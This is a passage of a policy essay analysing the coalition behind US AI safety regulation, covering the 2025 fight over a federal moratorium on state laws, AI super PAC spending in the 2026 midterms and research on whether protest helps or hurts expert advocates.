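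The opponents of a federal moratorium on state AI laws had little else in common. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists among them legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Unions as different as the Boilermakers, the nurses and SAG-AFTRA signed a joint letter with the AFL-CIO (2025). The Dallas Express reported that the head of the Teamsters wrote in opposition on behalf of 1.3 million members, and the union's email campaign, *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab*, cited child exploitation and copyright as well as lost jobs. Consumer and civil rights groups rejected every version of the moratorium in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

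On the last weekend of June, Cruz offered a compromise to Senator Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican opponent. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reports that Blackburn mainly wanted to protect Tennessee's AI laws and her long effort to pass a federal law on children's online safety. Cruz had aimed the exceptions at the two parts of the alliance that mattered most to her.

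Neither group accepted the compromise. Its exceptions did not cover state laws that placed an undue burden on AI systems, and lawyers for child-safety and artists' groups argued that laws written to control AI will almost always burden it. The AFL-CIO (2025) called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original. Songwriters of North America (2025) told senators that, for many of its members, state law was the only immediate way to fight unauthorized use of their work. Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She then joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey to strike the whole provision.

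Conservatives mobilized Republican voters and lobbied the president, which nobody else could have done. The activist Mike Davis went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators. He later told The Verge that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. That is only about 60 callers per state, but they were Republican voters calling Republican offices. Davis also texted the president and advised him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Given how much the White House's position mattered in Baumgartner and colleagues' study, keeping Trump quiet may have mattered more than all the calls.

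The alliance was weaker than the final vote of 99 to 1 suggests, because Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once he had lost. The contest before that was close. IAPP counts Blackburn among four Republicans who had openly opposed the moratorium from the start. Together with all 47 Democrats, they made 51 votes, a bare majority. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and nobody else had changed sides, the motion to strike would have failed. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" without her reversal.

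It is hard to say which part of the alliance was indispensable. Children's groups and musicians probably mattered most to Blackburn, and governors and conservative activists gave other Republicans reason to follow her. Unions, consumer groups and state Democrats helped keep 47 Democrats united, though most of them would probably have opposed a Trump-backed budget bill anyway. Specialists in AI risk, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped organize the other groups and supplied arguments about the bill's text, but their own main concern, the fear of catastrophe, played little part in persuading anyone.

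The victory had drawbacks for some of those who won it. Axios reported frustration in both parties at Blackburn's reversal, which could make it harder to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the children's bill she had championed for years. It also didn't settle the question of preemption. Later that year the industry's allies tried to put a similar provision into the annual defense bill, and after they failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. But the fight also created useful relationships, including one with Cantwell, who led the effort to strike the moratorium and is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January.

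### The September 2026 letter

Twenty organizations and five individuals signed a letter sent to the Senate on September 16, 2026, and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which works on AI policy in Washington. The signers had to agree on what they wanted, which is harder than agreeing that a bill is bad and should be blocked. The table sorts the organizations by their main work and shows how many had also signed a June letter against the Great American AI Act, a preemption bill.

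| Type | Signatories in September | Also signed in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk and AI policy | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project | 1 of 8 |
| Consumers, democracy and technology | Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Issue One, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project | 5 of 8 |
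| Children, young people and families | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies | 2 of 3 |
| Veterans | Common Defense | 0 of 1 |

The individuals included Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

No union, artists' group, church or civil rights organization signed the letter asking for frontier rules. All of these kinds of groups signed the June letter defending state laws, which had more than 130 signatories, according to Common Dreams (2026). The list in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* includes the service employees' and teachers' unions, the Writers Guild of America West, songwriters, voice actors, a ministry of the United Church of Christ and several parents' groups. The alliance defending state laws is much larger than the one asking for frontier rules, and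 only eight organizations belong to both.

The absences may have more to do with how the letter came together than with what the missing groups believe. A union usually needs approval from several officers before it signs anything, and the organizers may not have asked every group. The wording may also have put some off. The signatories told senators that the most advanced AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and a union that has spent two years warning its members about surveillance software might hesitate to sign that. It is striking that Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Common Cause accepted this wording.

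The signatories set out three minimum demands:

- The government, not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models and the way companies develop them, and companies should not be able to refuse.
- Federal rules should be a floor, so that states can add stronger ones.

The signatories mentioned protection for whistleblowers and rules for children's chatbots as worthwhile but outside the minimum. They did not ask for a power to block a model's release, although Design It For Us includes that power in its petition and Steinhauser had asked Trump in May to require approval before release. The minimum is weaker than what some partners want, as is normal for a joint letter. It does cover the summer's accidents fairly well, including the attack on Hugging Face, which a rule limited to released products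 would have missed.

Two weeks later, the Senate talks that the signatories hoped to influence had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The letter may still be useful as a list of conditions for the next Congress.

### Guardrails Action's demands to candidates

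Letters to politicians carry more weight when the signers can act against those who refuse. On October 7, Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter but not the September one, joined other progressive groups in writing to candidates. They warned of "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who did not commit to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

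The Guardrails Alliance super PAC announced on the same day that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed: two Republicans and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Nearly six months earlier, in April, children's, disability rights and AI safety groups had used The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) to ask Gomez and other Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's support.

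The super PAC Guardrails Alliance is itself a broad alliance. Wimbish reported that its early backers included the teachers' and university professors' unions, the Working Families Party, the women's group UltraViolet Action, and current and former tech workers. Tech workers have leverage the others lack, because a company that needs its engineers has to listen to them in a way it need not listen to consumers. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, wrote that pressure from tech workers preceded the decision by OpenAI's Greg Brockman to withdraw a $25 million donation from Leading the Future. That was five times the $5 million with which Guardrails Alliance started in June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance*.

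### Different meanings of "safety"

Guardrails Alliance describes its supporters as a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives. Critics inside AI safety worry that such a coalition holds together only because its members mean different things by "AI safety". A songwriter may mean that nobody should clone her voice. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), which unites more than 240 organizations, wants mandatory bias testing, privacy protection and no preemption. Congress could meet all these demands and still let a developer test a dangerous system without outside monitoring.

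Some critics argue that preventing a catastrophe would take drastic measures, such as limits on how much computing power a private company may own, or an agreement with China to stop frontier development. In their view, people will accept such measures only if they understand the danger. An alliance that talks about wages and deepfakes teaches the public that these are the danger, so it may grow without making those measures more likely.

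Some possible allies reject the safety researchers' view. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published the day before the September letter, suggested that the companies' heavy losses might explain talk of a slowdown better than safety does, and that the government could use existing laws. The left is also divided over whether to resist AI or build a version outside Silicon Valley's control, as Jackson (2026) found in June in *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*. Séb Krier, a Google DeepMind employee, complained that parts of the AI policy world had grown too comfortable with populism and were happy to sacrifice principles to advance their aims, as quoted in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

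Supporters of the alliance reply that its members can make the same demand for different reasons. Senate Democrats presented this variety as a strength in 2025 with the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The reply works best on federal preemption, because the same clause can threaten every member's law. Matsui (2025), a California congresswoman, cited both Tennessee's ELVIS Act and California's SB 53 in a letter defending state AI laws against a new federal ban. Musicians who defend the ELVIS Act against such a ban are also protecting SB 53, even if they have never heard of it. Tom Perriello, a candidate for Congress, put the issue in workers' terms in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026), which compares preemption to the 1990s trade agreement that many of them blame for factory closures.

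Independent audits are a plausible second demand of this kind. An auditor with access to a company's records could check how it handles dangerous abilities, what it does with children's conversations and, if the law required it, which books it had copied. But if the allies fill the auditor's list with their own concerns and the budget stays the same, the tests for rare, severe dangers may be cut first, because no large membership will notice they are gone.

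The case for a broad alliance is weakest when a bill is close to passing and its sponsors need to win over opponents with concessions. In 2025 the artists and children's groups refused Cruz's offer because their lawyers thought the exceptions were worthless. A better offer might have divided the alliance. Performers have reason to be tempted, since Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the NO FAKES Act, which would protect voices and likenesses nationally, as still waiting for a vote. Suppose the next Congress considers a bill that includes the NO FAKES Act, sets strong rules for children's chatbots and overrides only state laws on frontier models. Most of the alliance would get what it wanted. The safety groups would then have to ask unions and musicians to turn down a good bill because of a risk that few of their members joined to prevent. They would have a better chance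 if they had spent the previous year helping with strikes, lawsuits and the children's bill.

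## The case for election spending, and the 2026 results

Unions, parents and experts depend on legislators willing to sponsor bills, and a rich opponent can make sponsorship politically risky. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Fairshake took credit for his defeat, as White recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Other legislators could see that they might be targeted too if they opposed the industry. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, was the first big attempt to use this strategy for AI.

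A threat like this is cheap. Suppose an industry fund has $100 million, and 50 members of Congress are thinking about sponsoring a strict AI bill. Spending $10 million against each of them would cost $500 million, which the fund doesn't have. But if the fund promises to attack the first ten sponsors, nobody will want to be one of them, and the fund may never have to spend anything. A safety fund that promises to help anyone under attack could remove the fear just as cheaply, if legislators believe the promise.

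Donors on the safety side told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that they were motivated mainly by fear that industry money would silence candidates, more than by party or any particular policy. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). On this argument, the spending can work even if some of the candidates it supports lose, as long as other politicians see that supporting AI rules is a risk they can survive.

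### How the money reaches voters

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code don't have to name theirs publicly. When one of these nonprofits gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor without listing who funded the nonprofit. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs. In the second quarter of 2026, it transferred nearly $10 million to a super PAC (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

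Both networks also have a separate arm for each party. Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Public First uses Jobs and Democracy, led by Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Defending Our Values, led by the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Separate arms let each network run ads that sound like they come from party loyalists. American Mission's ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In the Illinois primaries, ads from AI and crypto groups included promises to fight President Trump (Fortune (2026)). A candidate's win with the help of such ads is weak evidence of what voters think about AI.

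### The two networks' money

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules and a single national standard | Stronger safeguards, with state rules kept unless federal ones are adequate |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million each, counting the Brockmans as one | Anthropic: $40 million to the nonprofit; its chief executive and five employees: $3.2 million to the super PACs |
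| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026, with affiliates | Over $80 million before Anthropic's second gift |
| Raised, by federal filings | Over $75 million by June 2026 | $12.9 million, latest listed gift June 22 |
| Spent on federal candidates | $27.9 million by November 6, possibly including allies | $23.3 million |

The larger fundraising figures come from the networks' own announcements. Leading the Future's $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)) covers affiliated groups and may include pledges that were never paid, such as the $25 million that Brockman withdrew. The $75 million comes from a tally of filings reported by KERA News (2026). For Public First, the gap arises mainly because the nonprofit does not report its income to the FEC. Its super PACs seem to have spent more than they raised, but Citation Needed's *Public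 First*, the tracker behind both figures, lists no gifts after June 22.

Spending totals differ by date and by what they include. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put all AI super PAC spending at just over $50 million in late June. By November 6 it was $72.3 million, including $44.4 million from the safety side, according to Gage. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, gives $79 million from a different tracker. The two trackers differ even on individual candidates. For Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, one lists $3.2 million and the other $4.8 million.

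Other figures cover either part of this money or more than it. The $48 million that Curi reported in October was for the safety side alone and included individual donors. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives a figure of just over $29 million, which covers only groups that favor the industry and leaves out nonprofits. The highest estimate, about $185 million, is in *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* and seems to count money raised or pledged. Headlines about $250 million include roughly $170 million from crypto.

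Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). If it had all of that money at the start, about $50 million does not appear in the totals for federal candidates. Some went to state politics, including a PAC supporting a candidate for governor of Florida, and some presumably paid for staff and general advertising. The rest is hard to trace. The Intercept found that the network moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

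### New York's 12th District

The networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan on June 23, 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $13.2 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports the same total for the two networks, $21.3 million. Other accounts give $27 million because they include other groups that backed Bores, which bring the spending on his side to about $19 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total.

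Bores came second. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39 percent of the vote. He had been the favorite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had contributed $10 million to help him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had campaigned on AI safety, and Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

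Both sides could claim some success. Leading the Future's target, Bores, had lost, but he said the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI". Carson said Public First was eager for another expensive fight, but Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, accused him of spin. "You only need to spin when you don’t succeed," Kovacevich said in a news report that Encode reposted. He thought neither side had got what it wanted, because the industry's money had not kept a supporter of regulation out of Congress and Public First could not say it had elected a champion.

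The day before the vote, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who gained support after they began. That is plausible, since the attacks made him nationally known. But Public First was advertising for him in the same months, so the rise in his support can't be credited to the attacks alone, and nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent on the race.

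How other candidates behaved afterward matters more for the protection argument. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies. Most of the ads it counted were about living costs, data centers or corruption, so they don't show that candidates were ready to sponsor a law on testing frontier models. In *The Flood*, written in the summer of 2026, Leicht says the New York fight made politicians more cautious and encouraged congressional leaders to advise members against taking any position on AI. Both accounts may be right, since a candidate can attack data centers on television and still avoid taking a position on frontier AI.

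The industry also became more cautious. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million available. The analysts Sledge interviewed thought the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

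A super PAC can improve its record by supporting people who are going to win anyway. Fairshake's supporters cited a success rate of 92 percent in November. White shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing efforts.

Most accounts of election night combined crypto and AI spending. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The side with crypto or AI money lost nine of them, on which the two industries had spent $74.7 million. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, where Brown won a Senate seat again. The two industries spent less than $11 million in total on the other eight losses.

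AI groups had put most of their money into primaries, and Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. The competitive races below are those where the two sides' records are clearest, though some of the sums are from the primaries.

| Race | Industry-side money | Safety-side money | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | None reported | Andrews (D) |
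| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (R) | Guardrails Alliance against Flint | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) | $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 from Public First for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th | None reported | $600,000 from Public First against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
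| Alabama 2nd | None reported | $960,000 from Public First for Marques (R) | Figures (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | None reported | About $270,000 from Public First for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

The Democrat won six of the seven races, whichever network had paid, and in Nebraska the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Gage says Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it chose, but if a five-point race counts as competitive, the Florida seat makes that one win in four. The Democrats that Public First's network backed also won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, while most of its Republicans lost.

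Groups that mainly attacked candidates appeared to do best. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's, with Jon Husted of Ohio on both lists. But nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, so his defeat is the best evidence that industry support can hurt a candidate, though it is only one case.

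AI probably mattered somewhat to voters. In an exit poll, 56 percent rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on how they voted. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people said the same of corruption and the cost of living. In a survey of more than 6,000 people earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local contests such as the data-center measures.

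### What donations and campaign contact can do

Two studies by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman help to explain these results. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), they worked with a liberal advocacy group that was asking 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members due to attend had donated to campaigns. The group told randomly chosen offices that these members were "local campaign donors" and told the rest that they were "local constituents".

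Congressional offices made the member or the chief of staff available 2.4 percent of the time when they thought they were meeting constituents, and 12.5 percent of the time when they knew the attendees were donors. Because the offices that knew were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to donors choosing friendlier legislators. But these percentages represent only about three and eight offices, and the experiment measured who came to a meeting, not how anyone voted afterward.

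This gives an AI company a reason to spend money on a candidate who is certain to win. The spending won't change the result, but the winner may be more willing to take the company's call. The experiment did not test super PAC ads, which help a candidate less directly than donations but can involve much larger sums, so their effect could be weaker or much stronger. The same reasoning applies to the safety coalition, whose staff can brief an office for free, but a donor in the district might get them a meeting with the chief of staff instead of a junior aide.

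In their other paper, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman tested whether campaigns change people's choice of candidate. They combined 40 earlier field experiments and ran nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero. They found effects in two unusual situations. One was when a campaign's opponent had an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find the voters who cared about it. The other was when campaigns contacted people long before election day, but that effect faded.

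Contact did change votes in some primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where people can't rely on party labels. That fits the networks' decision to spend $50.7 million in the primaries, although the New York result shows that even a primary can be hard to win with money when both sides are spending. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, whereas super PACs mainly buy advertising. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that television ads do shift votes, with larger effects in races below the presidency. A few million dollars might therefore matter in a close House race, but in November it would have had to overcome a national swing.

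The first exception, an unpopular position, may be the more useful one for the safety coalition. Accepting money from an AI super PAC could become such a position, and Annie Andrews tried to make it one by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". If the tactic works, ads about the industry's money could be more effective than ads about the details of AI safety.

### One network or many

Many employees of AI companies expect to become very rich when their employers go public, and some will want to spend the money on politics. Leicht fears they will find only a few groups able to use it, all with similar tactics. Those groups have mostly refused to accept federal preemption in exchange for safety rules, and they depend on allies who would reject such a trade. He thinks this is a reasonable bet for some groups but a bad one for the whole field.

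He also argues that a single large network provokes opposition. If "AI safety" means a few organizations with the same donors, the industry can raise money against them and attack anyone they endorse. A second network then has to respond, and the candidate ends up in a fight about AI money that neither side can settle by spending. His title for the New York episode says he spent $19 million "And All I Got Was Micah Lasher".

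Leicht's alternative is an "AI safety PAC in every backyard": many groups with different donors, parties and messages. One might present outside testing to Republicans as a national security measure. Another might help a moderate who likes the technology industry but wants narrow rules for frontier models, and a third could work with the populist left. In his view, getting politicians to care about AI safety costs fairly little once a group has a message that fits their own supporters, while extra money for getting them elected mostly goes into contests that are already expensive. He concludes that the coalition should try to get politicians to care almost everywhere before it spends more on electing them.

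New groups would need experienced operatives, a record in Washington and tested messages, so Leicht wants donors to commit money before they can sell their shares. Donors would also have to accept that good operatives won't take orders about tactics, and that safety groups will sometimes oppose one another.

Supporters of a single network expect Democrats to write the law, and believe Democrats can't win without unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. They conclude that the coalition should put all its resources behind that side. They also argue that a large network can more credibly promise to defend candidates. If ten groups have $3 million each, a candidate facing an $8 million attack has to hope that several of them will agree to help. And when safety groups ask for different things, legislators can choose the weakest request and still say that they listened to the experts.

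The field is already less concentrated than Leicht's description suggests. If Public First spent $23.3 million of the safety side's $44.4 million, other groups supplied almost half, though the two figures come from different trackers. Most of the newer groups lean toward Democrats, so the gap is on the right, where most of the candidates Public First backed lost. A Republican-leaning group would have had a bad year too, but it could be useful in the next Congress because, as Leading the Future points out, an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats had at most 56 on the first count after the election.

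The best arrangement might combine one large reserve for defending candidates with many smaller groups for persuading them. The reserve has to be large to fund quick responses to attacks. The smaller groups need to earn the trust of particular politicians, which will be harder for a national network with a reputation to defend.

### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic is a concentrated interest, since AI rules could cost or earn it billions of dollars. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect the policies Public First supports would benefit Anthropic's business. A leading developer profits from rules that slow smaller rivals. Kovacevich also blames the creation of Leading the Future on Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

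Anthropic said it made its first $20 million gift, in February 2026, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation (WYSU (2026)). A second $20 million seems to have followed in July. Public First says that Anthropic restricted its money to public education, so none of it can pay for campaigning. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have donated, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. When the nonprofit announced that it had raised $80 million, $20 million of that had come from Anthropic.

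The restriction is less important than it sounds. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's educational advertising, other donors' money can go to elections. The restriction also doesn't cover personal gifts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs in May, and five employees gave another $2.2 million in June, most of it in the two weeks before the New York primary. The claim about other donors may be true, but outsiders can't check most of it because the nonprofit doesn't publish its donor list.

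Leading the Future has the same problem more obviously. Its three largest gifts come to $75 million, about as much as its total reported fundraising by June, and its donors have billions at stake. Anthropic's money differs in that it supports rules that would also bind Anthropic. That makes a purely selfish motive less likely, though a company can accept rules that burden its rivals more.

Allying with a company is also a common way for weak interests to win, as Trumbull argued. The danger is that the company's interests may diverge from the coalition's. Anthropic might support mandatory testing but oppose a law that let the government stop it from training its next model. The coalition would then need money from people who had no shares in Anthropic, but many of the future donors Leicht has in mind will have made their money there. Public First could reduce the suspicion now by naming its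 donors, which the law allows, and by saying publicly which rules it would support over Anthropic's objections.

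## Does public protest help or harm expert advocates?

Most ways of building political capacity don't interfere with each other. Funding fellowships, for example, doesn't harm an alliance with nurses. Protest may be an exception. Leicht argued that protesters damage the reputation of the specialists who brief officials, and if he is right, donating to PauseAI weakens the rest of the safety coalition. But PauseAI's leaders think politicians take specialists' advice more seriously after seeing a crowd of protesters.

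Both views can be tested. Leicht should expect people who have just heard about AI protesters to trust a specialist group less, and legislators to turn down more of its meeting requests. Supporters of a movement should expect the reverse, either because protesters make the specialists look reasonable by comparison or because a crowd shows legislators what voters care about. Protest might also neither help nor hurt specialists, in which case the dispute is only about whether the next dollar is better spent on an organizer or an analyst.

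### How extreme groups affect moderate ones

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for a rise or fall in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more extreme members. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

In the experiment on climate, 1,656 people read about a group called Climate Action Today. The researchers randomly varied what the group wanted (an end to fossil fuels in homes and cars over 15 years, or an end to all fossil fuels within one) and how it behaved (peaceful marches, or damaging oil companies' property and throwing stones at their employees' cars). Everyone then read the same description of a second, more moderate group, which lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations. Support for the moderate group averaged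 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwing and 69.3 among the rest. Willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions was also higher among those who had read about the stone-throwing, at 53.1 compared with 48.9.

The extreme group lost much more than the moderates gained. In the other experiment, on animal rights, extreme tactics lowered ratings of the group that used them by about one point on a seven-point scale and raised ratings of the moderates by a quarter of a point. The moderates' gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. If you picked at random one person who had read about extreme tactics and one who had not, the first would rate the moderates higher about 54 times in 100.

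Simpson and colleagues also found that the gain in support for moderate groups came from other groups' radical tactics. Extreme demands pursued peacefully did not change that support in either experiment. This matters for AI because the best-known protesters make drastic demands but use moderate tactics. Stop AI, a small group in San Francisco, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, but marches and petitions are far more common. These experiments suggest that a peaceful march for a ban on superintelligence would neither help the specialists by making them look more moderate nor hurt them by association.

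The researchers pointed out that the design may make the extreme groups' effect look better than it is, because people read about the two groups one after the other. In ordinary life, weeks may pass between hearing about a blockade and hearing about a think tank, and people may not distinguish the two groups as clearly.

The journal article *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had the pollster YouGov question the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware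 of Just Stop Oil tended to become warmer toward Friends of the Earth. Simpson also led the online experiments, so the two results are not entirely independent.

Social Change Lab measured a 0.06-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth, but the UN climate conference took place at the same time, which makes the rise hard to interpret. Awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with about 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Taken at face value, those numbers explain 0.02 points, a third of the rise. Greater awareness of the blockades was not associated with more support for climate policies, and there were hints that people who already disliked environmental groups became slightly more opposed to these policies.

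Other experiments have not found this gain. The largest, described in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, showed 8,001 French people one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or no protest. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme protests caused larger losses, and support for moderates did not increase.

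*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) isolated the effect of one tactic more cleanly. Its 1,698 German participants read about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin, in versions that differed mainly in whether the activists stood in a park or blocked the street. Blocking the street cut approval of the action from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale, but did not change support for the activists' demands or feelings toward Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement. The sample was younger, more male and further left than the German population.

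Two smaller projects had mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found a gain for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people but not in an American one with 455. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which disruptive protest put people off the activists without reducing support for the wider movement.

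Leicht predicts that protest harms moderate groups, but studies have mostly found a small gain or no effect. He has better evidence that it harms the cause itself, which matters to specialists because they need their policies to be popular too. The French result supports him on this, but the German experiment and the two by Simpson and colleagues do not. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* also supports him, describing three American experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic lowered support for the cause. People's own predictions suggest a bigger backlash than most of the experiments found. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 percent of Americans said that disruptive protest lowers their support for climate action, and 13 percent said it raises it. Many of the 46 percent probably disliked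 the cause already. Among Republicans, 69 percent said it lowers their support, which is a reason for caution in a coalition that needs Republican sponsors.

### Three years of Just Stop Oil

One-off experiments cannot show what happens when opponents have years to respond. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed the group from 2022 until it gave up disruptive protest in March 2025. Its main demand was a narrow one, that no new licences be granted for fossil fuel projects, including North Sea oil and gas.

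Just Stop Oil was very good at getting noticed. In April 2023 a climate march in London drew at least a hundred times as many people as any of the group's protests, yet the small disruptive actions that month got more press coverage. Newspaper articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in articles about the group. But when the researchers surveyed 250 people that July, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil and only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. As the campaign went on, reporters quoted its members less and angry bystanders more.

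Over the same summer, public opinion moved toward issuing new licences, mainly because Conservative voters changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues doubt that the protesters caused this, since so few people knew what they were demanding, and think ministers' talk of energy security is a likelier explanation. By February 2025, opinion had moved back. The researchers conclude that the campaign had no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or licences, though it did push both main parties to take a position.

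If a campaign gets an issue into the news without changing anyone's mind, safety advocates could see that as a failure or as most of what they need. Such a campaign is of little use when the public is against them, but it is more useful when the public already agrees and politicians are ignoring the subject.

### How legislators judge a march

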